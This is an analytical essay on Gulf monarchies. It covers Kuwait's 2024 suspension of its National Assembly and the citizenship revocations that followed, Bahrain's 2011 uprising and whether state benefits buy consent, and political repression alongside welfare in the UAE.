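For about fifteen years after the war, emirs and members of parliament mostly kept to the rules. In 2003 the ruling family separated the offices of crown prince and prime minister, which made it easier for members to challenge a prime minister because he was no longer the next ruler.

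The case that the Assembly restrained the ruling family rests largely on its challenges to Sheikh Nasser al-Mohammed, the prime minister and the emir's nephew. In 2006 members submitted the first request in Kuwait's history to question a prime minister, and they pursued him repeatedly over the next five years. One member, Faisal al-Muslim, alleged that he had given money to members of the Assembly. In December 2010 three others, Musallam al-Barrak, Saleh al-Mulla and Jamaan al-Harbash, brought a motion that nearly forced him from office. In November 2011 protesters entered the Assembly building, and Sheikh Nasser resigned within weeks.

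If al-Muslim was right, the affair reflects badly on the members who took the money. It also suggests that elected members had enough influence for their votes to be worth buying, unlike members of an appointed council.

The emir dissolved the Assembly after the resignation, and in 2012 he cut the number of candidates each voter could choose from four to one. Choosing four had let political groups run together. The opposition boycotted the next election, and turnout fell from nearly 60 percent to 40 percent. Members of organised blocs gave way to individuals who relied on small tribal or sectarian followings and competed for attention. New Lines Magazine reports more than three times as many requests to question ministers between 2012 and 2020 as between 2006 and 2012, or more than double the yearly rate. The emir's change to the voting system therefore caused some of the chaos that his brother,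 Sheikh Mishal, later blamed on members.

### What members did with benefits

Members of Kuwait's parliament used their votes to protect and increase what citizens received from the state. In 2013 they passed a law under which the state took over many citizens' old consumer loans and wrote off the interest, at a cost of roughly $2.6 billion. In 2016, after the oil price collapsed, they agreed to higher electricity and water charges for businesses and for foreign residents, who could not vote, but exempted citizens' homes.

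The government raised petrol prices by decree in September 2016, which infuriated members of the Assembly. The emir dissolved the Assembly in October, and several candidates won seats in the election that followed by promising to defend public jobs and subsidies. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Debt, Decree, and Development*, the new Assembly and later ones blocked cuts to public wages and subsidies, as well as a value-added tax that the Gulf states had agreed to introduce.

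Kuwaitis already had representation and used it to avoid paying tax, which reverses the old argument that untaxed people do not demand representation. The same institute reports that about 85 percent of employed Kuwaitis work for the state, and that wages and subsidies account for 80 percent of the budget, against 9 percent for investment. State employees gain little from a thriving private sector and have a great deal to lose from a pay cut, so members of parliament who resisted reform were representing these voters' interests.

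The Assembly's influence is harder to judge. Saudi Arabia has had a value-added tax since 2018, while Kuwait had none when the emir suspended the Assembly. But Qatar, with no parliament to block the tax, had also put it off. Both countries have far more oil and gas per citizen than Saudi Arabia, so they need the revenue less.

Members also traded favours individually with the government. Candidates promised voters jobs, promotions and medical treatment abroad, and the government supplied these to members whose support it wanted. Kuwaitis called the Assembly elected in 2013 the "Delegates' Assembly", mocking members who ran errands for their constituents. Co-optation through state money is usual in the Gulf, but in Kuwait elected members helped distribute the benefits.

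### The order of 10 May 2024

Sheikh Mishal, who had spent his career in state security and the national guard, became emir in December 2023. He dissolved the Assembly in February 2024 over a member's offensive remarks. But the April election gave the opposition 29 of the 50 seats, about as many as before. He postponed the first session, and on 10 May, a few days before it was due to take place, he dissolved the Assembly again and suspended seven of the constitution's 183 articles for up to four years. He and the cabinet took over the Assembly's powers.

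| Article | What it provides (or the part suspended) |
|---|---|
| 51 | The emir and the Assembly share the power to make laws |
| 65, in part | The emir has a limited time to sign or return a bill |
| 71, in part | The Assembly must review emergency decrees |
| 79 | No law takes effect without the Assembly's approval |
| 107 | An election must follow a dissolution within two months |
| 174 | Constitutional amendments need a two-thirds vote of the Assembly |
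| 181 | Nobody may suspend any part of the constitution, except under martial law |

Sheikh Mishal suspended more articles than earlier emirs had, adding those on emergency decrees and lawmaking. This removed the need for a future Assembly to review the laws he issued during the suspension.

The last article in the table forbade suspending the constitution's provisions except under martial law, which was not in force. The emir's order suspended that article too, but it still applied when he signed. Verfassungsblog (2024), a site for constitutional lawyers, therefore called the suspensions unconstitutional. The constitution contains no mechanism for such a suspension, although MEED's *Kuwait navigates unchartered political territory* compares it to an inbuilt circuit breaker and describes the four-year limit as part of the rules. The limit comes from the emir's own order, so he could presumably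 extend it by another order.

The emir also did not follow the article on the succession, although it was not among the seven he had suspended. On 1 June he named Sabah al-Khaled, a former prime minister, as crown prince without the Assembly's approval, because no Assembly was sitting.

### The emir's case

In his speech, Sheikh Mishal spoke of "unimaginable, unbearable difficulties and impediments" and promised not to let anyone use democracy to destroy the state. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kuwait*, he complained that members' demands over the new cabinet had encroached on his constitutional rights. He also accused unnamed politicians of interfering in the choice of a crown prince.

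Deadlock was evident in Kuwait's ten cabinet resignations and four elections between 2020 and 2024. Only one Assembly since 2006 had completed its term. MEED's *Kuwait’s prospects take positive turn* describes multibillion-dollar projects that moved back and forth between the design and bidding stages for years because parliament blocked the approvals. The best-known loss came earlier, in December 2008, when the cabinet cancelled a $17.4 billion joint venture with the American company Dow Chemical after members had threatened to question the prime minister about it. Members had argued that the price was too high in the middle of a financial crash. They may have been right, but the contract was already signed, and Kuwait later had to pay Dow about $2.2 billion in damages for cancelling it.

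Al-Majed, in *Kuwait needs political stability to implement reforms*, defends the suspension, arguing that members had abused the Assembly's tools and overstepped their role. Arab Reform Initiative's *With Parliamentary Suspension, Kuwait Has More to Gain Than Lose* also sides with the emir. Brown (2024), in *Kuwait in Suspended Animation*, agrees that too many people could veto decisions but does not accept suspension as the remedy. Seventeen years earlier, he had argued that a short suspension would only postpone the old quarrels, while a long one would end in unaccountable government and a ruling family that treats public money as its own.

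The debt law is the best test of these arguments. The previous law expired in 2017, and the Assembly repeatedly refused to replace it, so the government could not borrow and had to drain its reserve fund to pay salaries. Members had said that the government might misuse the money or borrow to avoid reform. In March 2025, ten months after suspending the Assembly, the emir issued his own law, which allows 30 billion dinars ($97 billion) of debt, or about $60,000 for each citizen, and bonds that last up to fifty years. Governments had failed to get a law through the Assembly for more than six years, so he was right about the obstruction. Whether the members' fears were justified depends on how the government spends the money, and citizens no longer have representatives who can question it about that spending.

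The economic results are less impressive. More than a year after the suspension, the research group Gulf House wrote that economic development was as stagnant as ever, which suggests that the Assembly was not the only obstacle.

### The missing review

The order of May 2024 also contained a timetable:

1. Within six months, a committee of experts would draft amendments to the constitution.
2. The cabinet and then the emir would consider them.
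3. Within four years, the amendments would go to a referendum or to a new Assembly.

Brown noticed that the wording was almost identical to that of the 1976 order. The reviews after the 1976 and 1986 suspensions both failed, and the constitution was restored unamended.

The committee's deadline passed in November 2024. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found more than a year after the suspension that the emir had not formed a committee, while Gulf House wrote of one that had submitted nothing. In September 2026, *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements* (Stockwood, 2026) referred to constitutional revisions as under way but did not name a committee or describe a draft. Two months later, *الذكرى الـ 64 لإقرار الدستور الحصن المنيع في مواجهة التحديات الداخلية والخارجية* (2026), in the newspaper Al-Anba, marked the constitution's 64th anniversary by praising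 it as a social contract between ruler and people. If a review is happening, the government has made very little about it public.

The clearest official statement about the Assembly's future is Decree-Law 63, through which the emir suspended its internal rules in May 2025. The decree treats the closure as temporary. According to Arab Times' *Kuwait Suspends National Assembly’s Internal Regulations Amid Parliamentary Freeze* (2025), the suspension lasts until the four years run out or voters elect a new Assembly, whichever comes first. Until then, the Assembly's staff work under the prime minister and lose their special allowances.

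### Who is still a Kuwaiti

Without an Assembly, the government began revoking citizenship on a large scale. The authorities announced more than 42,000 revocations between August 2024 and March 2025. The government does not publish a full count, but Stockwood, writing for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, puts the total at about 70,000 by September 2026.

Stockwood also estimates that 250,000 to 300,000 people have lost their citizenship once dependants are included, and calls this almost a quarter of Kuwaitis, but it would be 16 to 19 percent of about 1.6 million citizens. Even that may be too high, because many of the 70,000 are foreign-born women who became citizens by marrying Kuwaitis, and their children normally take their father's nationality. The figure of 70,000 is safer, and at a little over 4 percent of citizens it is still extraordinary for a country without civil conflict.

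People usually learn from a newspaper that they are on the list, and they cannot challenge the decision in court. They hand in their documents, sign a waiver and receive a temporary identity card for stateless people. They then have a year to recover an old nationality or find a new one. This is often impossible, because Kuwait does not allow dual nationality and many gave up their first passport to become Kuwaiti. Without valid papers, they may lose their jobs, pensions, bank accounts and free health care. The government has made some exceptions for the foreign wives of citizens, who can keep their jobs.

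The government says it is correcting fraud. Some fraud is real, since families have added strangers to their nationality files to get them benefits. But a woman who became Kuwaiti through marriage, under the law of the time, had deceived nobody. Brian Katulis of the Middle East Institute suggested to the Foreign Policy Research Institute that the government also wants a smaller welfare bill. The saving can't be very large if only one citizen in twenty-five loses citizenship. Political motives explain some cases better, since critics and former members of the Assembly are among those affected. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) reports that Decree-Law 52 of May 2026 widened the executive's powers to revoke citizenship, including that of Kuwaitis by origin, whose families were in the country by 1920.

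Decree-Law 79, which the emir issued on 23 August 2026, bars naturalised citizens from voting, standing for election or accepting appointment to any representative body. Earlier law let them vote after a long wait. Al-Jarida's *صدور مرسوم بقانون بتعديل بعض أحكام المرسوم الأميري بقانون الجنسية الكويتية* (2026) prints the decree in full. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights believes the ban also covers naturalised citizens' descendants, but the new clause does not mention them.

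The decree on who may vote is weak evidence that some kind of Assembly will return, because a government that never meant to hold another election would have little reason to issue it. It is better evidence that the emir wants to choose the electorate first. Gulf House had expected something similar, with a restored Assembly that only founding families could elect and that had no say over the crown prince.

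### The trials of former members

In early September 2026 the Court of Cassation, Kuwait's highest criminal court, passed final sentences on former members of parliament for things they had said or posted. The table draws on the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). The table's last entry is a ruling by a state security appeals court on 8 September.

| Former member | Sentence | Offence |
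|---|---|---|
| Musallam al-Barrak | 3 years | False news |
| Salem al-Namlan | 3 years | False news |
| Muhannad al-Sayer | 3 years | Challenging the emir's powers; false news |
| Saleh al-Mulla | 2 years | Challenging the emir's powers |
| Badr al-Dahoum | 1 year | Insulting the judges of the Constitutional Court |
| Mohammed al-Mutairi | 8 years | False news; leaking documents; challenging the emir's powers; insulting the judiciary |

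Al-Barrak and al-Namlan were abroad. Their case concerned posts about a scheme, begun in 2023, to collect fingerprints and facial scans from everyone in Kuwait. According to Al-Anba's *التمييز تصدر حكمها بقضية بصمة المويزري* (2026), the court held that the posts went beyond permissible criticism and spread rumours that weakened the state's prestige. It also overturned the acquittals of about fifteen other defendants, twelve of them former members, and convicted them without imposing a punishment. Each had to post bail of 1,000 dinars, and having a conviction on record gives them a reason to stay quiet.

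Two of the three men who brought the motion against the prime minister in 2010 are among those with prison sentences. But trials of politicians should not all be read as revenge. Arab Times' *Former MP Saleh Ashour Sentenced to Three Years in Embezzlement Case* (2026) reports that the same court sentenced Ashour, a former member, in June 2026. Six days earlier it had given three years to Sheikh Talal al-Khaled, a former interior minister from the ruling family, in two cases over official expenses, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Court Sentences 'Royal' to 3 Years in Funds Scandal Case* (2026). Courts can evidently punish a sheikh without a parliament. But the emir appoints the judges, and a sheikh he wanted to protect would no longer face public questioning by hostile members.

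### A parliament without the oil or the army

Sheikh Mishal could dismiss the Assembly without the risk an early modern king faced of losing the taxes his parliament voted him. The oil company kept paying the treasury, which kept paying salaries, and the officers who might have defended the constitution took their orders from him. Even the Assembly's power over the budget was weaker than it looked, because the government could carry on with the previous year's. Members could block new measures, such as borrowing or taxes, but could not stop the emir from dismissing them.

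Kuwaitis still had a say in government for most of those decades. Members of parliament removed ministers and settled a succession, which no citizens' body in Qatar or Saudi Arabia could have done. But they could enforce their powers only against ministers, and relied on the emir's willingness to keep to the constitution. He did not need Kuwaitis' taxes, but he was more willing to keep to it when he needed their political support. Abdullah al-Salim needed that support against Iraq's claim to Kuwait in 1961, and Jaber al-Ahmad needed it in 1990, after Iraq drove him into exile. Rivalries within the ruling family also helped parliament, since competing sheikhs backed their own allies among its members.

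Little of this applied in 2024. Iraq was no longer a danger, the other Gulf rulers approved, and the United States made no public objection. Kuwait faced a foreign threat again when Iran attacked in 2026, but the emir still held his territory and had large foreign funds to draw on, and he did not recall the Assembly. A threat from abroad seems to help citizens only if the ruler thinks he cannot survive it without their support.

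Public opinion could still matter. Gulf House cites polls in which most Kuwaitis regard the Assembly as necessary, although many concede that it worked badly. Both earlier suspensions lasted more than four years, and pressure built slowly each time. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2025 that Kuwait's leaders may have gained only a respite. Under the emir's timetable, Kuwaitis or a new Assembly should vote on amendments by May 2028, but no institution in Kuwait can enforce it.

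## Bahrain in 2011: whether benefits buy consent

Most Kuwaitis stayed at home when their emir suspended parliament in 2024, and the state went on paying their salaries. The rentier bargain would explain why they did not protest, but so would fear of arrest or weariness with parliament. Bahrain is a harder test of the claim that benefits lead to acceptance, because in February 2011 its king promised cash to every family and faced an uprising three days later.

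Bahrain is a group of small islands off the Saudi coast. The ruling Al Khalifa family, which conquered it in 1783, is Sunni Muslim, but most citizens are Shia Muslims. The government has not published figures for the two groups since 1941, and outside estimates of the Shia share range from just under 60 percent to 75 percent.

### From the grant to the crackdown

In early February 2011, while crowds in Cairo were demanding that Egypt's president resign, King Hamad added 155 million dinars to welfare spending over two years, according to TradeArabia's *Bahrain pumps another $411m into budget* (2011). On 11 February he ordered a payment of 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) to each Bahraini family. Emirates 24/7's *King Hamad gifts $260m to Bahraini families* puts the total cost of these payments at no more than 100 million dinars.

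The Royal Court presented the grant as thanks to a loyal people, according to TradeArabia's *King Hamad gifts over $2650 to Bahraini families* (2011). It marked ten years since voters approved the National Action Charter, a programme of political reform. Gengler (2011) explains in *Ethnic Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf* that protesters chose the same anniversary, 14 February, because the king had also issued the 2002 constitution on that date, on his own authority, and that the king's opponents saw that constitution as proof that the promised reform was false.

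The first protests were small, and riot police met them with tear gas and rubber bullets, killing at least one person. Protesters then camped at the Pearl Roundabout in Manama, the capital. According to Clarke (2025), in *The New Rentierism in the Middle East*, they said they would leave only when the king agreed to reforms including elections and a constitutional monarchy. Before dawn on 17 February, security forces attacked the camp while people slept, killing at least four and wounding more than 230, according to the Los Angeles Times. Protesters retook the roundabout two days later. The Congressional Research Service's *Bahrain* reports that opposition groups raised their demands in response to the force, and many protesters now wanted to end Al Khalifa rule.

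In mid-March, at the king's request, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police crossed the causeway from Saudi Arabia. Over the following days, Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout and demolished the monument at its centre. The Gulf monarchies also set up a $20 billion aid fund for Bahrain and Oman. An even split would give Bahrain $10 billion, nearly forty times the cost of the family grants.

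That summer, under foreign pressure, the king appointed five lawyers from abroad to investigate. They presented their findings in November as the *Report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry* (Bassiouni, Rodley and colleagues, 2011). The commission found that the security forces had used excessive force and abused detainees, in many cases to the point of torture, and that courts had held unfair trials. It received 559 complaints of torture, all but nine from Shia, according to The Independent. PBS's *Independent Commission* reports 35 deaths, and Human Rights Watch attributes 20 to the authorities, including five to torture in custody. The government could hardly dismiss the findings as hostile, since the king had chosen the investigators.

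The commission also found that employers and universities had dismissed thousands of workers, professionals and students. Gengler counts more than 2,000 people who lost public-sector jobs on suspicion of joining the protests. A government job can therefore keep people obedient without making them content, because the state can take the job away.

### Why 1,000 dinars did not help

Bahrain's oil revenue per head is well below that of other Gulf states, so the king had less to give. The family grant came to roughly $500 per citizen, and the extra welfare spending added about $700 over two years. Ten times as much might have kept more people from protesting.

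But the way the state treated Shia citizens would probably have limited the effect of a larger sum. Among the people Gengler surveyed in 2009, 13 percent of Sunni households had a member in the police or army. None of the 127 employed Shia men who described their work reported a job in either. The state instead recruited Sunnis from Yemen, Syria and Pakistan and gave many of them citizenship. The difference was smaller outside the security services. About 38 percent of employed Shia worked for the state, compared with 50 percent of employed Sunnis, and the gap remained after Gengler adjusted for sex and education. Many Shia therefore had state jobs, the classic rentier benefit, and a good number protested anyway.

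Bahrain's rulers thought Shia citizens were more dangerous as armed police than as unemployed civilians, so they withheld police jobs, the most effective form of co-optation, from the people they most needed to co-opt.

Votes also had unequal weight. In the 2010 election for the lower house, districts won by the main Shia party had an average of 9,533 voters, compared with 6,196 in other districts. The smallest district had 770 voters and the largest 16,223. Cash payments could not make up for this, as opposition leaders said. "This is about dignity and freedom—it's not about filling our stomachs," said Ibrahim Sharif, the Sunni head of a secular left-wing group, who later received a five-year sentence.

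Ordinary protesters gave a more mixed account of their cause than politicians, who like to describe theirs as lofty. In MEED's *Social unrest hits the Gulf*, one protester said the protest was not about money, but listed jobs among the things he wanted, along with rights and freedom. Others complained about housing and unemployment. Income mattered to them, but they connected it with political power because the people who controlled the government also decided who got jobs and land.

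### Gengler's survey of 435 households

For decades, scholars had used national statistics to try to answer a question about individuals: whether better-off citizens are more accepting of their government. Gengler conducted the first mass political survey of Bahrainis. The government's statistics office drew a random sample of 500 households, and his interviewers completed 435 interviews between January and June 2009, using a questionnaire from the Arab Barometer, a regional polling project. About a third of the households they approached refused or did not answer, and the interviewers then tried a house three doors away. Unrest kept them out of some Shia villages, and women made up only 29 percent of the Shia respondents.

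Respondents rated their household's economic situation and said whether they had joined a demonstration in the previous three years. The table shows the estimated probability of having joined one, with age, sex, education and religiosity held constant.

| Household economy | Sunni | Shia |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 7% | 48% |
| Good | 16% | about 50% |
| Poor | 29% | about 50% |
| Very poor | 45% | 51% |

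Prosperity was associated with much less protest among Sunnis but had no detectable association with protest among Shia. The bottom row is unreliable because only seven people in the whole survey described their situation as very bad, but the difference between "good" and "poor" is based on many more answers.

*Bahrain's Sunni Awakening* (2012), Gengler's summary for a wider audience in MERIP, goes too far in extending this result to opinions. In his dissertation, better-off Shia gave somewhat more favourable answers on four of six political questions, including how well the government was performing, while better-off Sunnis did so on only two. Being better off shifted these answers by a modest 6 to 14 percent of the scale, whereas being Sunni rather than Shia shifted answers by 26 to 60 percent. Money seems to have improved some Shia's opinions of the government without stopping them from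 protesting.

The survey has a more basic limit as a test of the rentier bargain, because it measured how comfortable people felt rather than what the state gave them. A Shia shopkeeper who prospered without government help had no particular reason to be grateful to the state. The survey also took place two years before the uprising, so it cannot show how people reacted to the grant.

Still, the results suggest why the king could survive with so many citizens against him. He needed only enough loyal supporters, especially in the security forces. When the protests grew, Sunnis formed a mass movement, the National Unity Gathering, and held large rallies for the government, partly out of fear. State media described the uprising as an Iranian plot, although the commission found that the government's evidence did not establish a link to Iran. In a 2016 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Gengler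 argued that Gulf rulers can win support more cheaply by stressing threats and promising security than by handing out welfare.

This method had a drawback, because frightened supporters resented every concession to the opposition. Many also complained that the state spent its money pacifying critics and took their own loyalty for granted. Within a year, a youth group that had split from the National Unity Gathering was drawing thousands to weekly rallies and demanding a larger share of benefits and more say in decisions.

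### Emergency spending elsewhere in the Gulf

Other Gulf rulers also spent heavily in 2011, and most had much more to spend. The table lists the main sums they announced.

| | Emergency spending | Protests in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 1,000 dinars ($2,650) per family; $411 million more for welfare | Uprising from 14 February |
| Saudi Arabia | About $130 billion in February and March, for housing, jobs and pay, much of it spread over several years | Almost nobody came to a protest planned for 11 March in Riyadh; repeated Shia protests in the east |
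| Kuwait | 1,000 Kuwaiti dinars (about $3,600) per citizen and free basic food for more than a year, announced in January | Protests by stateless residents, whom the grant excluded; opposition rallies until a crowd entered parliament in November |
| Qatar | Pay rises of 60 percent for civilian state employees and more for army officers, in September | Almost none |

The Saudi package came to well over $6,000 per citizen, at least five times as much as Bahrain's, and Saudi Arabia stayed much calmer. This does not prove that the spending kept the country calm, because the government also banned demonstrations and filled Riyadh with police on the day of the planned protest. The package included 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police, so the welfare and the repression overlapped.

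The other two countries fit the theory worse. Qatar was already quiet months before its pay rises, so they cannot be the reason. Kuwaitis received more per person than Bahrainis, but their protests still forced out a prime minister that November. Kuwait's opposition did not try to overthrow the emir, so perhaps the money made people less radical. It is just as likely that Kuwaitis had less reason to be radical because they could vote.

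A simple comparison of spending and protest can also mislead in both directions. Rulers spend most when they expect trouble, as Oman's sultan did in the 1970s, which makes spending look less effective than it is. The richest states can afford the largest packages but may be calm for other reasons, which makes spending look more effective than it is. Separating these effects would require similar states that faced similar unrest and did not spend, and no Gulf monarchy fits that description.

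Clarke thinks scholars should look for the effect of oil money in how oil-rich states intervene in their neighbours' uprisings. Ten countries in the region had major uprisings in 2011 or 2019, and in nine of them an oil-rich neighbour sent money, weapons or troops to the side resisting democracy. In Bahrain, the soldiers funded by Saudi and Emirati wealth probably did more to save the king than the grants funded by his own. Clarke does not claim that intervention alone defeated these movements, and it mattered much less in Tunisia than in Bahrain. But the argument explains how oil can protect a ruler whose own citizens refuse to give up political power in return for benefits.

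### Which benefits citizens would give up

If benefits do help a ruler, it matters which ones people value most. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) describes two experiments in Qatar that made people choose between competing subsidies and kinds of state spending. Researchers can rank benefits by combining many such choices, since each shows which benefit a person would give up to keep another. Asking people whether they value free electricity would reveal little, because nearly everyone does.

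The Qataris ranked the benefits in a clear and consistent order. The study concludes that the bargain depends mainly on public goods from which nobody can be excluded, and less on private patronage. This counts against the idea that Gulf rulers buy people's support one by one with jobs, land and favours. Because a ruler cannot withdraw clean streets or public safety from one household, as he can a favour, the benefits that citizens value most may be the least useful for punishing critics.

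The experiments show what Qataris want from the state if it has to cut spending, but not that they would turn down a vote in exchange for those benefits or see the benefits as payment for not having one.

### Whether people in oil states want democracy

Nimah Mazaheri's book *Hydrocarbon Citizens* (2024) examines whether benefits buy consent, using five waves of Arab Barometer polling and two 2018 surveys in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Mazaheri argues that oil has given people in exporting countries distinctive political attitudes, with more faith in government and little demand for change. Mazaheri gives three reasons. Oil income is unpredictable, so people want a strong government to manage it. Individuals can hardly profit from oil directly, so they depend on the state to do so. And Western companies once exploited the region's oil, which led people to favour state control.

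In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, Giacomo Luciani, a founder of rentier theory, accepts the general finding but finds little support in the polls for any of the three reasons. Gulf governments have mostly spent more in booms and cut back in slumps, a poor record for governments trusted to smooth out oil income. Anger at foreign companies was strong in Iran and Iraq but not in Saudi Arabia, the Emirates or Qatar. Luciani prefers the older argument about taxation. He also doubts that poll respondents felt free to say what they thought.

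### Acceptance and consent

Defenders of the Gulf monarchies say their citizens do consent. People report high trust in their rulers, and young Qataris rank stability far above having more say in government. Rulers also consult their citizens. In the traditional *majlis*, a regular open gathering at the home of a sheikh or other notable, a citizen can bring a complaint or argue for a policy in person, which few voters in large democracies can do. On this view, elections are one way for a ruler to learn what people want, and may not be the best way in a small society with strong families and tribes.

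Some of the best evidence on whether benefits buy consent comes from Moritz, a critic of rentier theory. *Slick operators* draws on more than 130 interviews about Qatar, Bahrain and Oman, most of them from 2013 and early 2014. Loyal citizens said they supported the state because it responded to them and, in most cases, because they shared an identity with the ruling elite, not because of the money they received. Protesters spoke of political rights and holding the state to account, and rarely mentioned material interests. People may be reluctant to admit that money influences them, but if the loyalists were sincere, benefits alone do not explain their support.

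A contented citizen and a frightened one may give a pollster the same answer. Gengler's experience in Bahrain shows that the fear was real. A government research centre cut his questionnaire from about 110 questions to 65, then declined to run the survey in case the results displeased its superiors. A police chief later summoned Gengler and had a full copy of the questionnaire on his desk. A respondent who worked for the political police had supplied it.

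His data also give a rare measure of how far people adjust their answers to the interviewer. He asked people to rate their trust in the prime minister, the king's uncle, on a four-point scale. Shia interviewed by a Sunni reported about 1.3 points more trust than Shia interviewed by another Shia. Sunnis reported about a third of a point less trust when the interviewer was Shia. Cross-sect interviews mostly took place in mixed neighbourhoods, where people may hold milder views to begin with, so the interviewer's sect probably does not explain all of these differences. Even half of the 1.3-point difference would be enough to make a distrustful population look undecided.

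The answers are still informative despite respondents' fear. More than half of the Shia respondents told a stranger that they had no trust at all in the country's most powerful politician. If people will say this in Bahrain, high trust elsewhere in the Gulf probably reflects some real approval. Dismissing every favourable answer as a product of fear would also make the critics' view impossible to disprove.

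Researchers can also make it safer to answer honestly. In a list experiment, half the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the ruler". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.3, about half the people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed whether they do. High trust measured this way would be much better evidence of real trust than high trust reported in answer to a direct question.

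Popular support for a ruler would be evidence of approval, but consent also requires that people can refuse without being punished. A Qatari who likes the emir today has no safe way to express disapproval next year. Isolated critics in a quiet country may find it harder to speak than Bahrain's Shia did, who had whole villages on their side. The *majlis*, where citizens can bring complaints to rulers, doesn't solve this because the host alone decides what to do about them.

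Bahrain's government would not let even its own supporters reconsider their support. During the uprising Muhammad Al Bu Filasa, a Sunni and former army officer, spoke at the Pearl Roundabout and urged other Sunnis to join the protests. The authorities arrested him within hours. When he emerged several months later, he apologised and retracted his words on state television.

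## The United Arab Emirates: surveillance and prison alongside generous welfare

The United Arab Emirates has imprisoned its leading advocates of an elected parliament, even though its citizens are among the best provided for in the world. A shortage of money does not explain this repression as it might in Bahrain, where the king had less oil money per citizen than his neighbours and may have turned to force because he could not afford enough generosity. The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary rulers, with about 1.4 million citizens among more than 11 million residents. Abu Dhabi owns most of the oil, and its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is also the federation's president.

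### What citizens receive

Housing is the easiest benefit to measure. In early 2026 Abu Dhabi Housing Authority (2026) announced a package worth 4.21 billion dirhams for 2,652 citizens, or about 1.6 million dirhams ($430,000) each. Half of the money was loans, but 914 people received finished houses worth almost 2 million dirhams on average. The next package, in time for Eid al-Adha, brought the year's total to 5.76 billion dirhams, according to Abu Dhabi Housing Authority. The federal housing programme is less generous. Dubai Media Office reports 3,567 approvals in 2025, worth 2.5 billion dirhams, mostly financing. How much Emiratis get therefore depends partly on which emirate they come from. The state news agency puts home ownership among citizens at about 91 percent, a figure repeated in Associated Press of Pakistan's *UAE housing sector boosts family stability, wellbeing in 2026* (2026).

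Citizens also get free public schooling and health care, and many have government jobs. For those in private companies, the state tops up salaries and pays child allowances through the Nafis programme. It began in 2021 with a budget of 24 billion dirhams over five years, and Khaleej Times' *UAE's Nafis extended* (2026) reports that the government has extended it to 2040.

In return, citizens are expected to stay out of politics. The country does not allow political parties, and its law on associations forbids "interference in political matters". A 2021 cybercrime law prohibits sharing information that officials consider misleading or harmful to the state's reputation. A 2014 counterterrorism law allows life imprisonment or death for setting up or running a terrorist organisation, and prosecutors have used it against a group that campaigned for reform.

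### The Federal National Council

The Federal National Council is the only national body for which Emiratis vote. The seven rulers appoint half of its 40 members and voters elect the other half. Each ruler also chooses the voters in his emirate by selecting an electoral college and deciding its make-up, according to the UAE Government's *The Federal National Council*. These colleges had 6,595 members in total in 2006, 135,308 in 2011 and 224,279 in 2015, when 35 percent of them voted. By 2023 there were 398,879, according to ANI's *National Election Committee announces electoral college lists for FNC elections 2023* (2023). That is more than a quarter of all citizens, children included.

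The Council's powers have not grown in the same way. The government lists passing, amending and rejecting federal laws among its functions, but the constitution, in the English text of Constitute Project's *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*, leaves the rulers in control of each step:

- If the Council rejects a bill, or amends it in a way the rulers dislike, the president can still enact it with the approval of the Supreme Council, which consists of the seven rulers.
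- The Council comments on the budget, and the rulers then approve it. UAE Ministry of Finance's *UAE Federal Budget Yearbook 2026* (2026) calls the Council's part "discussion and feedback".
- Members may debate any general subject unless the cabinet tells them that doing so is against the country's high interests.
- Members can question ministers but cannot remove them, because ministers answer to the president and the other rulers.
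- The president can dissolve the Council with the rulers' approval, although a new one must meet within sixty days.

The Council may be able to block constitutional amendments, which need the votes of two-thirds of the members present. But the article that sets this requirement also applies the procedure for ordinary laws to amendments, and the rulers can pass ordinary laws over the Council's objection, so even this veto is doubtful. Kuwait's emir suspended a parliament that had for years blocked his borrowing, but the Emirati rulers have no such reason to suspend the Council.

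### The petition of 2011

In February 2011 the president tripled the size of the electoral college by decree. A month later 133 Emiratis petitioned him and the other rulers for a parliament with full legislative powers, elected by all citizens. Shaheen's *Activists seek direct and universal FNC elections* reports that the petitioners said the decree had inspired them and described taking part in decisions as a tradition older than the state. Dawn's *UAE activists demand right to elect parliament* also mentions the revolts in Egypt and Tunisia, and a demand for a share in the oil wealth.

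The signatories included professors, lawyers, engineers and three current or former judges. Few of them were probably short of money. Amnesty International's *There Is No Freedom Here* (2014) describes what happened to them and other reformers. In April 2011 State Security arrested five activists, including the blogger Ahmed Mansoor and the economist Nasser bin Ghaith, for insulting the country's leaders on an internet forum. In November a court sentenced them to up to three years in prison, and the president pardoned them the next day. The lawyers' and teachers' associations had also called for change, and the government replaced their boards with its own nominees. In December it stripped six critics of their citizenship. Officials later told them to look for another nationality, and imprisoned them when they refused.

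That same year the government raised federal employees' pay, in some cases by as much as 100 percent.

### The trial of the UAE94

The arrests of 2012 went much further. Most of those detained had ties to al-Islah, an association that had operated openly for nearly 40 years and had supporters among judges, lawyers and academics. Prosecutors accused them of running a secret organisation to seize power and linked it to Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement whose candidate won the Egyptian presidency that June. The trial of 94 people, now usually called the UAE94, opened in March 2013. In July the Federal Supreme Court convicted 69 of them, eight in their absence, and sentenced them to between seven and fifteen years in prison. It acquitted 25, including all thirteen women.

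Emirati rulers had some reason to worry about an organised Islamist movement in 2012. But the prosecution's evidence consisted largely of confessions, and defendants told the court that interrogators had tortured them during months in secret detention. The judges called these claims baseless without ordering a forensic examination, and the defendants could not appeal to a higher court. The government told Amnesty International that the men had received "a free and fair trial in accordance with international standards", but it had kept foreign journalists and independent observers out of the courtroom.

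Many of the sentences were for ten years and ended from 2022 onwards, but the state did not release most of the prisoners. The 2014 law appears to let it hold people indefinitely in "counselling centres" if they still pose a terrorist threat, a term the law does not clearly define. Human Rights Watch's *UAE political prisoner dead after alleged ill treatment torture* (2025) describes the case of Ali al-Khaja, who should have left prison in August 2022. Guards found al-Khaja, 59, dead in his cell on 19 November 2025, a day after officials told him his father had died. No independent doctor has examined the cause of his death.

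### Ahmed Mansoor

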